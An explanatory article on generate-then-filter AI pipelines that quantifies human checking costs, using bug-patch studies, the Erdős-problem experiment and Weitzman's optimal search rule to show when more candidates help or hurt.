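# The human cost of checking when AI proposes many candidates

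## How generate-then-filter pipelines work and what is left to the person

Generate-then-filter is a way of working with an AI system whose single answers are too unreliable to use without checking. The system produces several answers to the same task, an automatic step discards or ranks some of them, and a person inspects what remains and accepts one answer or none. People use this method for software bug fixes, mathematical proofs, edited images and business documents. Generating extra answers now costs little, but reading them still takes a person's time, and each bad answer is another that the person might accept by mistake. Whether more answers lead to a better final choice depends on how often the answers are good, how well the person can tell good answers from bad ones, how valuable the person's time is, and how much harm a wrong acceptance does.

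Each AI-generated answer is a *candidate*, and *n* is the number of candidates for one task. A *filter* is any automatic test or model that removes or ranks candidates before a person looks at them. That person is the *checker*, and the *checking cost* is the time or money that one inspection takes. This cost varies widely by task. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, budgets 20 seconds per image. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that experts took about 109 minutes to assess one piece of work in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks.

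*Best-of-n* means generating n candidates and keeping the one judged best, and coding tools now offer it as a feature. A forum post, *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that its coding agent Codex can return several solutions to one task for the user to pick from. In *Pick your agent*, GitHub invites customers to assign agents from different companies to the same task and compare the results, which arrive as draft changes for a person to review.

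### One bug, many patches

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind at Google. Given a bug report, a coding agent (a language model that can search code, edit files and run tests in a loop) works for up to 25 steps and produces a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. In the experiments it made 20 separate attempts at each bug. The filter begins with checks that take little compute, dropping patches that break existing tests or fail to build, and patches whose own last test run failed. For the remaining patches, it uses one language model call to write a short specification of a correct fix from the bug report and the original code, and a second call to judge the patch against it.

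The engineers kept n at five or fewer when they used the system live on 198 bugs in which a program tried to use a missing value. After filtering, the system took a majority vote among the remaining patches and sent one to a human reviewer. That patch entered the codebase only if a code owner accepted it.

The reviewer still has to catch faulty patches that pass the filter, even at its strictest setting. For one such patch, the bug report called for changing number formatting only in a particular situation, but the agent flipped a constant that changes the formatting everywhere. The filter accepted the patch because the machine-written specification also left out that restriction.

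Using several different agents makes it more likely that at least one candidate is good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, collected the patches that six coding agents had submitted for the same 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real software issues that uses tests to decide whether a fix works. For 443 of the bugs, at least one of the six patches worked. The best single agent fixed 396, and picking a patch at random for each bug would fix 388 on average. A language model that read all the candidates and chose one also fixed 396, no more than the best agent, although nobody knows in advance which agent that will be. Yang and colleagues' own selector, which looks for edits that recur across patches, fixed 426.

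For one of the other 57 bugs, in the web framework Django, all six patches were wrong. Some fixed the function that prepares certain settings and others fixed the call that uses them, but the bug needed both fixes. A checker should reject all six. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) express the general limit as an inequality: no selector can succeed on a larger share of tasks than the share that have a good candidate in the pool. Yang and colleagues got past this limit in the Django case only by combining two partial fixes into a seventh patch.

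### Coverage

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the n candidates is good. Suppose each candidate is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then each is bad with probability $1-p$, all n are bad with probability $(1-p)^n$, and

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, coverage is 5% at n = 1, 40% at n = 10 and 92% at n = 50. The tenth candidate adds 3.2 percentage points of coverage and the fiftieth adds 0.4, but both take the same time to read. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the programmer Willison (2025) was sceptical of running several agents at once because his reviewing speed was already the bottleneck with one, though he later changed his mind for some work. In the developer survey behind *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), 72% of participants wanted to review at most five machine-generated patches for a bug,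 and another 22% would review up to ten.

Benchmarks report coverage as *pass@k*, with k in place of n. Evaluators usually generate a larger number N of candidates per task, count the M good ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{N-M}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that a random set of k candidates misses every good one. For answers that are better or worse, as opposed to right or wrong, the counterpart is the expected quality of the best of k, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

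Better sampling can help a little. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) proves that if each try succeeds with probability $p$, no sampling scheme can raise coverage, the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates is correct, above $kp$ (or above 1). With $p = 0.05$ and 20 candidates, independent sampling reaches 64% and the ceiling is 100%.

The larger error is overestimating coverage, which happens when tasks differ in difficulty and the formula uses the average $p$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula then gives an upper bound, which real coverage reaches only if every task has the same success rate. In the Google data, a single attempt succeeded 11.3% of the time, averaged over 174 bugs that people had reported. Independent attempts at that rate would cover 91% of the bugs by the twentieth try. The measured figure was 27%, because most of the bugs had success rates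 near zero and repeated attempts did not fix them. These rates are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models do better, but differences in difficulty will produce the same kind of shortfall at any average success rate.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise a model's single-try rate but lower its coverage, so that it solves fewer problems in 256 tries. Whether the model is better before or after that training depends on how many candidates someone will check.

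Coverage measures only how often at least one of the candidates is good. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small model of that year answer competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the automatic methods they tried for choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one, raised the share of correct final answers at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

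### Picking and accepting

A checker at the end of the pipeline may have the job of *picking* or *accepting*. In picking, the checker only has to compare the candidates in a set and return the best one. In accepting, the checker says yes or no to a single candidate, which requires a standard for what is good enough, whatever else is in the pool.

Extra candidates affect each job differently. For the picker, an added candidate may be the good one that was missing, or a bad one that looks better than the good one already there. A picker who has to return something will return a bad candidate whenever the pool has no good one, as with the six Django patches.

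Comparison does have an advantage, though, because the places where two candidates disagree are good places to look for an error. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, measured this advantage with a language model as the judge. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and scored each one separately. When the top scores were close, it compared the leading solutions in pairs. This pairwise step raised the number of correct final answers from 457 to 467 out of 500 on one mathematics benchmark and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on another. They also expected the judge to err more often with larger pools, but on problems with at least one right answer in the pool, accuracy rose with pool size. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well written, and so easier to recognise. It is unclear how far this carries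 over to people, because the model scored each solution in a fresh conversation, while a person who reaches the two-hundredth solution has read the other 199.

When a person accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, the risk of error on each candidate stays the same as n grows, fatigue aside, but there are more candidates to get wrong. Suppose a careful checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad candidates. By the same formula as for coverage, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over fifty bad candidates is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

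Many real jobs involve both choosing the best candidate and deciding whether it is good enough. A developer with three draft changes from three agents picks the most promising and then decides whether it is fit to merge. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a production rule that combines the same two steps in an automatic selector. The selector chooses a patch with both a valid fix and a valid test for the bug if there is one, otherwise a patch with a valid fix alone, and otherwise nothing.

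### How good is the judge?

The same few numbers describe any judge that says yes or no, whether a person or a filter. The *base rate* $p$ is the share of good candidates in the pool that the judge faces. The *true acceptance rate* $t$ is the share of good candidates that the judge accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* $f$ is the share of bad ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are good:

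$$\text{precision}=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The language-model stage of Google's filter supplies a worked example. Among the patches that reached it, 19% were good. It accepted 76% of the good patches and rejected 58% of the bad ones, so $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.42$, and precision comes to 0.30. (The paper's running text puts the false acceptance rate at 0.28, but only 0.42 reproduces the precision of 0.30 in its table.)

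Two further terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, each candidate gives the judge some amount of evidence in its favour. Good candidates give more on average than bad ones, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence the judge requires before saying yes. If both curves are normal with equal spread, then $d' = z(t) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. For Google's filter, that gives 0.71 + 0.20, or about 0.9.

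The first row below uses Google's measured rates, and the other rows change one thing at a time. The counts are for 1,000 patches.

| Judge | p | t | f | d′ | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's filter | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 144 | 340 | 0.30 |
| Stricter criterion | 0.19 | 0.385 | 0.115 | 0.9 | 73 | 93 | 0.44 |
| Higher sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.098 | 2.0 | 144 | 79 | 0.65 |
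| Lower base rate | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 38 | 399 | 0.09 |

A stricter criterion raises precision but rejects half of the good patches that the filter used to accept, while higher sensitivity loses none of them. The judge in the last row is as able as the judge in the first, but more than nine in ten of its acceptances are wrong because so few of the patches were good.

Criterion and sensitivity can also change separately in practice. OpenAI could make its automatic code reviewer report only critical problems or as many as possible by changing the instructions, which traded missed bugs against false alarms. A newer model reduced both. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers structured but unchecked evidence about patches. The reviewers caught more defective patches but also rejected more sound ones, which looks like a shift of criterion.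 Evidence from running the official tests helped five of six reviewers both catch more defective patches and reject fewer sound ones.

### Three measures of success

What counts as an improvement depends on whether one cares about the chance that a task ends with a good result, the precision of what gets accepted, or *net value*. Precision matters most to people who have to rely on the accepted results later. Net value is the worth of the good results minus the harm from bad acceptances and the effort spent checking.

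They can conflict even with n fixed. Google's strictest combination of filters, which also skipped bugs that looked hopeless, raised the success rate of the patches shown from 11% to 53% by cutting the number of bugs with a patch to show from 174 to 12. At one patch per bug, the reviewer reads 12 patches instead of 174 but gets roughly 6 fixes instead of about 20.

A made-up example with 100 tasks shows what happens as n grows. In 30 of the tasks, each candidate has a 30% chance of being good, and in the other 70 the AI system never produces a good one. The checker reads the candidates for each task in turn, accepts 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones, and stops at the first acceptance or after n candidates. Accepting a good candidate adds 100 to the total score, accepting a bad one subtracts 20, and each inspection subtracts 1.

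| n | Good results | Bad acceptances | Precision | Inspections | Net value (nearest 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 47% | 100 | 530 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 34.1 | 38% | 364 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 51.7 | 31% | 543 | 770 |
| 20 | 23.8 | 67.7 | 26% | 703 | 330 |

As the number of candidates per task (n) grows, good results keep rising and precision keeps falling, while net value peaks at n = 5 and then drops. The solvable tasks mostly finish early, so later inspections go largely to tasks where any acceptance would be a mistake. The best n also depends on how much harm a bad acceptance does. It would be eight if a bad acceptance did no harm, and one if each reduced net value by 60 instead of 20.

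## How many candidates must be checked for each good one

Precision, the share of accepted candidates that are good, also gives the amount of reading behind each good result. If 30% of the patches that pass Google's filter are good, a checker reads 1/0.30, or about 3.3, of them for each good one. To derive this from the filter's error rates, start with N candidates. The filter passes $Npt$ good ones and $N(1-p)f$ bad ones, and the checker reads them all. Dividing that total by the number of good ones gives

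$$\text{reviews per good candidate}=\frac{pt+(1-p)f}{pt}=1+\frac{(1-p)f}{pt}.$$

The 1 is the good candidate, and the fraction is the number of bad candidates that the checker reads along the way. Without a filter, every candidate gets through, so $t=f=1$ and the formula reduces to $1/p$. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue for filters that reject as many bad candidates as possible while losing almost no good ones.

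The table applies it to two filters that both keep 95% of good candidates ($t = 0.95$). One lets through 30% of the bad candidates and the other lets through 3%.

| Base rate p | No filter | f = 0.3 | f = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 32 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 316 | 33 |

When half the candidates are good, the choice of filter hardly matters. At a base rate of 1%, the checker reads 32 candidates for each good one with one filter and 4 with the other. Bad candidates then outnumber good ones 99 to 1, so the checker mostly reads bad candidates that the filter let through. Raising the true acceptance rate $t$ from 95% to 100%, its maximum, only reduces 32 reviews to 31. Lowering the false acceptance rate $f$ can help much more, because it can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. To keep the load at two reviews per good candidate, $f$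 must equal $pt/(1-p)$, which for small $p$ is slightly below the base rate $p$.

Filters for mathematical proofs can let through many invalid ones. Nie and colleagues tested some filters using weak language models as judges, to imitate problems that are too hard for the judging model. With each filter set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, their best method accepted 10% of invalid proofs on competition problems and 38% on research-level problems. If 1% of candidate proofs are valid, a 38% false acceptance rate means that people must review about 40 proofs for each good one.

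The formula doesn't count the good candidates that the filter discards. At a base rate of 1%, a very strict filter with $t = 0.10$ and $f = 0.003$ needs about 4 reviews per good candidate, the same as the better filter in the table, but it discards nine of every ten good candidates. That may be acceptable when more candidates are very easy to generate, but not when the pool holds only one good candidate, which the filter would probably discard.

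### The Erdős problems, stage by stage

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for each stage of a real pipeline, including failures. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then listed as open on a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. Unlike the patch pipeline, which had many answers to one bug, this pool held answers to many different problems, but the number of candidates checked for each good one is calculated the same way.

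Aletheia's built-in verifier, which judges proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. They judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial, because Aletheia had worked from a faulty statement or misread a sound one.

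Only five of the 13 appeared to be new results. Three of those settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. In five other cases Aletheia had found a solution that was already in print, and in the remaining three it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature.

| What counts as a good answer | Good answers | Answers graded per good one |
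|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 3.2 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 15 |
| Correct for the intended question and apparently new | 5 | 40 |

Every row uses the same filter and the same 200 answers, and only the standard changes. A verifier that looks for logical errors helps with the first row, but it does little to catch flawless proofs of the wrong statement, so people had to find those.

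Those people did not all spend the same effort. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant areas, and the team asked them to narrow the pool quickly, accepting that some of their judgements might be unreliable. They left 27 answers for a smaller group of experts, who consulted outside specialists when a proof was right but its novelty was unclear. The experts therefore examined about two answers for each meaningful one, and most of the 15 reviews in the table were quick ones by people whose time was less scarce. The initial graders acted as a second filter, so any good answer they wrongly rejected never reached an expert.

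Feng and colleagues describe the last step as the longest and most arduous, harder than checking the mathematics. They had to find out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. On Bloom's site, "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. In late 2025, Sawhney and Sellke reported in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved.

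Earlier solutions can be hard to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A checker can stop reading a proof after finding a fatal error, but has no such stopping point when a search turns up no earlier solution. The team's count of new results fell from as many as nine to five while they searched and consulted outside experts, and they call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

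Working out what Erdős had meant could take just as long. For problem 75, the website had copied his wording accurately, but the wording in his own paper was wrong. More often, Aletheia misread an ambiguous technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Supplying them would be easy and would raise the share of meaningful answers before anyone had to read them.

Nobody knows how many good answers the filter rejected. The team did not have enough experts to grade the output for all 700 problems, so it left the 488 answers the filter rejected ungraded. If none of those were correct, then 9% of the gradable pool was technically correct and the filter wrongly accepted 22% of the bad answers. If they included another 63 correct answers, then 18% of the pool was correct, and the filter wrongly accepted 24% of the bad answers and rejected half of the correct ones. Either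 way, people reviewed 3.2 answers for each correct one, since that figure depends only on the answers they graded. Grading a random sample of perhaps 50 rejected answers would have given a rough estimate of how many correct ones were lost.

### Higher base rates since December 2025

Those runs are a year old, and AI mathematics has advanced a lot since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates the main advances. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In November Levent Alpöge announced that, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

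The closest successor to the Erdős study in scale is OpenAI's October 2026 release, for which a model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The 372 are 9% of the problems attempted, about the same share as the 63 technically correct answers among 700 Erdős problems, but they include some of the most important questions in mathematics. Liu reports that within days, three manuscripts had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen revised. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, so the early withdrawals probably understate the error rate.

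A higher base rate greatly reduces the number of reviews needed to find each good result, but it can increase the total amount of reading. Suppose a newer model answered half of the 700 Erdős problems correctly and meaningfully, and a filter with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.3$ screened its answers. The checkers would need 1.3 reviews per good answer, down from 15, but they would have about 440 answers to read, up from 212. Roughly 330 of those would be good, and a better filter could remove at most the 105 bad ones. Checkers would still have to read the correct mathematics, compare it with the literature and decide whether it matters, and that work grows with the number of successes. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) lists a threat to peer review among the worries that the October release raised.

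The base rate also depends on which problems people choose. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom picked the open problems on his site that he judged most difficult and interesting, and these became 68 conjectures stated in Lean. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other recent models resolved none. Repeated attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five.

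Checkers can have a lot of work even when the success rate is high. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, which comes to between 11 and 17 reports per solved problem. The organisers were not trying to keep that number low, because they were comparing four AI systems and wanted more than one opinion on each proof. A journal that wanted only one correct proof of each result could stop checking much earlier.

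For most announced results, nobody outside the laboratory can do this arithmetic. "Successes are announced and failures are not", as the mathematician Terence Tao put it in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote. Tao also advised Feng and colleagues to report their failures prominently, which is why their study can show how much checking each good answer took.

### Longer and subtler candidates

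Counting reviews treats them all as equally expensive. If confirming a good candidate costs $c_g$ and rejecting a bad one costs $c_b$ on average, the formula becomes

$$\text{checking cost per good candidate}=c_g+\frac{(1-p)f}{pt}\,c_b.$$

For a proof, $c_g$ is usually the larger of the two, because one fatal error is enough for rejection, while acceptance requires following every step. How much larger depends on how hard the errors in bad proofs are to find. In the 1% row of the table with $f = 0.3$, the checker examines 31 bad proofs for each good one. If the good proof takes ten hours to confirm and each bad one takes 15 minutes to refute, the total is about 18 hours. If each bad one takes three hours, the total is about 104 hours.

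A filter mostly removes bad proofs with glaring errors, so the bad proofs that remain are likely to be harder to refute. A filter that halves the number of bad proofs may therefore save much less than half of the time the checker spends on them.

Length matters too. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a mathematical model of discovery by generating and checking, suggest that the checking cost rises as a power of the candidate's length:

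$$\text{checking cost}=k\,L^{\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the length, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $\beta$ is at least 1. With $\beta = 1$, an argument twice as long takes twice as long to check. A larger $\beta$ represents arguments whose parts the checker has to compare with each other as well as read. Two proofs in OpenAI's October release run to 62 and 199 pages. The longer one takes 3.2 times as long to check at $\beta = 1$, and about 10 times as long at $\beta = 2$. *NOVA* gives no measured value of $\beta$, so these figures only show how much the checking time depends on it.

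A proof's page count can also understate the work of checking it. The 62-page proof, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues noted in October that nobody had confirmed either result, so a checker who wants to be sure of the proof has to read those papers as well.

Bad writing makes a correct proof harder to check and may cause a reader to reject it. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read an AI-written paper about one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away whether or not the proof was right.

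The human effort of checking a proof depends much less on its length when a computer verifies the steps. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean certificate. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new. Those two questions took the longest in the Erdős study.

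### Checking time as the limit on discovery

Avestimehr and colleagues use their model to work out what a fixed budget can buy. Suppose that someone has a budget $B$, that generating a candidate costs $c_{\text{gen}}$, and that checking it costs $\bar\tau$ on average. If every candidate gets checked, the largest affordable number is

$$N^*=\left\lfloor\frac{B}{c_{\text{gen}}+\bar\tau}\right\rfloor.$$

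The expected number of new good results is then approximately

$$\frac{B}{c_{\text{gen}}+\bar\tau}\,tp,$$

where $p$ is the share of candidates that are both good and new, and $t$ is the checker's own true acceptance rate. The approximation holds when good results are rare enough that the same one seldom turns up twice in a batch. If checking costs far more than generating, $c_{\text{gen}}$ barely affects the sum and the number of discoveries is close to $Btp/\bar\tau$. Cheaper generation then achieves almost nothing.

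If a candidate costs $2 to generate and $200 of an expert's time to check, a $10,000 budget covers 49 candidates. Making generation free would raise that to 50, while halving the cost of checking instead would raise it to 98.

With a filter, the expert no longer reads every candidate. This example uses the same prices, a base rate of 2%, and an expert who makes no mistakes. Without a filter, each good result takes 50 candidates at $202 each, so the budget buys about one. With the better filter from the table ($t = 0.95$, $f = 0.03$), each good result takes about 53 generated candidates but only 2.5 expert reviews, for a total of about $615. The budget now buys 16 good results, if the filter costs nothing to run. Generation also rises from 1% of the spending to 17%, so its price has more effect on the total.

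There is no general rule for dividing money between generating and checking candidates once a filter or ranking decides which ones get read. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that the best split depends on how quickly a candidate's chance of being good falls with rank, which varies between filters.

The expert in this example never accepts a bad candidate. Real checkers do, and *NOVA* shows that the error rate they can afford shrinks as good candidates become rarer. To keep the bad share of accepted candidates below $x$, the checker's false acceptance rate must satisfy

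$$f\le\frac{pt}{1-p}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x},$$

if one sets aside repeats of results already found. At a base rate of 10% and with $t = 0.95$, a checker who wants at most one bad result in ten acceptances can afford to accept about 1.2% of bad candidates. At a base rate of 1% the limit is about 0.1%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap: a system finds the easy results first, so its own progress lowers $p$ and a standard of checking that used to be good enough no longer is.

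Meeting the tighter limit takes more time per candidate. The paper models the false acceptance rate as falling with a power of the effort spent on each one, $f\propto w^{-a}$. If $a = 1$, doubling the effort halves the false acceptance rate. A tenfold drop in the base rate then requires about ten times as much effort per candidate, and the checker must also go through ten times as many candidates to find a good one, so the checking effort per good result rises about a hundredfold. If $a$ is smaller, extra effort removes fewer errors and the increase is even larger. The paper describes this part of the model as stylised, and the real exponent for human checkers is unknown.

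In *FrontierMath Erdős*, attempting the problems was more expensive than checking the proofs, the reverse of what the discussion so far assumes. Lean checked the proofs automatically, while each attempt cost up to $300, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of one resolution at roughly $10,000. A cheaper model would therefore solve more problems for the same money. People still have to understand the five solutions that GPT-6 Astra found. Bloom has written informal explanations of them, which he regards as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

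## When to stop looking: optimal search with costly inspection

The calculations so far treat every candidate as either good or bad, so a checker who has found a good one has no reason to read on. But candidates often differ by degree, as when two patches both fix a bug and one is neater. The checker then has to compare the best candidate found so far with the chance that one more inspection turns up something better. Economists worked out the best way to do this in the 1970s, and their solution also gives a benchmark for what a large pool of candidates could be worth.

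### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces n closed boxes. Each box holds a reward $X$ and costs $c$ to open. Pandora knows how likely each possible reward is but not which one a box holds, and she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, stops when she likes and keeps the best reward she has found. She may also have a fallback that she can take without opening anything. For a checker, the boxes are candidates, opening one is an inspection, and the fallback is to reject them all and, say, fix the bug by hand.

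Planning for every possible order and outcome would be hopeless with more than a few boxes. Weitzman proved that one number per box is enough. Suppose the best reward so far is worth $z$. Another box adds $X-z$ if its reward is higher than $z$, and nothing otherwise. The *reservation value* of a box is the $z$ at which this expected gain just pays for opening it:

$$c=E[\max(X-z,\,0)].$$

The right-hand side falls as $z$ rises, so the equation has only one solution. (Weitzman's own equation also includes an interest rate and a waiting time.) Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

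The best option to try first can be one that costs more and is worth less on average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) repeats an example from Weitzman, without the interest rate, in which a firm can develop two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper, never fails and saves more on average. But its reservation value solves $15=0.5(100-z)$, which gives 70, while omega's solves $20=0.2(240-z)$, which gives 140. The firm should therefore try omega first and develop alpha only if omega fails, which is worth 78 on average after development costs. Starting with alpha is worth 75, because the firm would go on to try omega whatever alpha saved.

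Only the upper end of the distribution affects a reservation value, since a searcher can always ignore a bad result. A checker may therefore do better to read an unusual candidate with a small chance of being excellent before a safe one, provided there is time to read both. If the firm could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, the safer one.

Beyhaghi and Cai outline a short proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no other policy does better. The proof can be pictured with an investor who pays to open each box and, if Pandora keeps its reward, takes whatever part of it exceeds the reservation value. By the definition of $z$, the investor breaks even on average as long as Pandora keeps every reward that exceeds the reservation value of its box. Pandora now pays nothing, and each box is worth to her the smaller of $X$ and $z$. Her earnings can't exceed the expected maximum of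 these capped values. If she declined a reward above $z$, the investor would lose money and the two together would earn less. Under Weitzman's rule she never declines such a reward, because the boxes still closed all have lower reservation values, and she always ends up with the highest capped value. In the example, alpha's capped value is 55 or 70 and omega's is 0 or 140. The expected maximum is $0.2\times140+0.8\times62.5=78$, as before.

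For candidates that are either good or bad, the equation reduces to $z=R-c/p$, where $R$ is the value of a good candidate, $p$ is the chance that this one is good, and $c/p$ is the checking cost per good result without a filter. Checking is worthwhile only if a good result is worth more than $c/p$, and the checker should start with the candidates with the highest chance of success per dollar of checking.

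### Stopping early compared with a fixed best-of-n

If one model writes all the candidates for a task and nothing distinguishes them in advance, they all have the same reservation value. The ideal checker reads until one candidate exceeds it. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, and measure both quality and cost in standard deviations, with the average candidate at zero. The equation becomes

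$$c=\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z)),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of candidates below $z$. With an unlimited supply, the checker needs $1/(1-\Phi(z))$ inspections on average. The accepted candidate is better than $z$ on average, but the excess exactly pays for the inspections, so the expected quality minus the total cost is $z$ itself.

The last two columns of the table show what a checker gets by reading a fixed number n of candidates and keeping the best, where n is optimal.

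| Cost per inspection | Reservation value | Average inspections | Average quality accepted | Quality minus cost | Best fixed n | Quality minus cost at fixed n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 38 | 2.32 | 1.94 | about 40 | 1.76 |

Stopping at the right moment takes about as many inspections on average as the best fixed n but gives a better result. A checker with a fixed n of six reads all six candidates even if the first is superb, and has to stop there even if all of them are poor.

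AI researchers have used the same idea to reduce computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) uses a reward model, which scores answers automatically, as the checker. The distribution of scores is unknown, so the algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the reservation value and stops generating once the best score exceeds it. It matched the quality of a fixed best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings with a rule that updates its estimate of the score distribution after each answer. On mathematics problems, one small model reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 answers, compared with 55.2% with a fixed 32. A weaker model averaged 15.8 answers because its scores varied more, which delayed stopping.

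Generating answers one at a time is slower than generating them all at once, but this matters less when a person does the checking, because a tool can produce 32 candidates in parallel and the person can still stop reading after the third.

### Why a larger pool cannot hurt an ideal searcher

For someone who follows Weitzman's rule, extra candidates never make the search worth less, but the gain from adding them shrinks quickly. Suppose the inspection cost is 0.1, as in the first row of the table, and rejecting everything is worth the same as accepting an average candidate. The search is then worth 0.30 standard deviations with one candidate, 0.76 with five, 0.87 with ten, and 0.90 with twenty, which is almost the value of an unlimited pool.

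This holds because the searcher can ignore the additions and do whatever she would have done with the smaller pool. *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice* (Kuksov and Villas-Boas, 2009) uses the same reasoning to show that more independent alternatives are always better for someone who evaluates them one by one.

In the made-up example with 100 tasks, net value fell when the number of candidates per task rose above five because the checker had to keep reading until one passed or all n had been rejected. A checker who could stop after five rejections would have achieved a net value of 1,040 with twenty candidates available, the same as with five.

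Ignoring the extra candidates must also take no effort, but it does take effort if nobody can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose a pool holds ten candidates, five of them good, and someone mixes in 90 bad ones. The checker now needs about 17 inspections on average to find a good one, up from about two, so even an ideal searcher would be better off with the original ten.

### Going back to an earlier candidate

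The secretary problem is a different, widely known stopping problem. An employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer wants the best applicant but knows only how each compares with the earlier ones. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017) gives the classic solution, which is to pass over the first $1/e$ of the applicants, about 37%, and then accept the next one who is better than all of them. When there are many applicants, this rule selects the best one about 37% of the time.

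The secretary problem is usually the wrong model for AI candidates. The checker can return to a rejected patch, and can choose the best one by reading the whole pool. The second-best patch is usually worth almost as much as the best, but choosing it counts as a failure in the secretary problem. The 37% rule would also have the checker pass over the first 37% of the pool, even if the first candidate were excellent.

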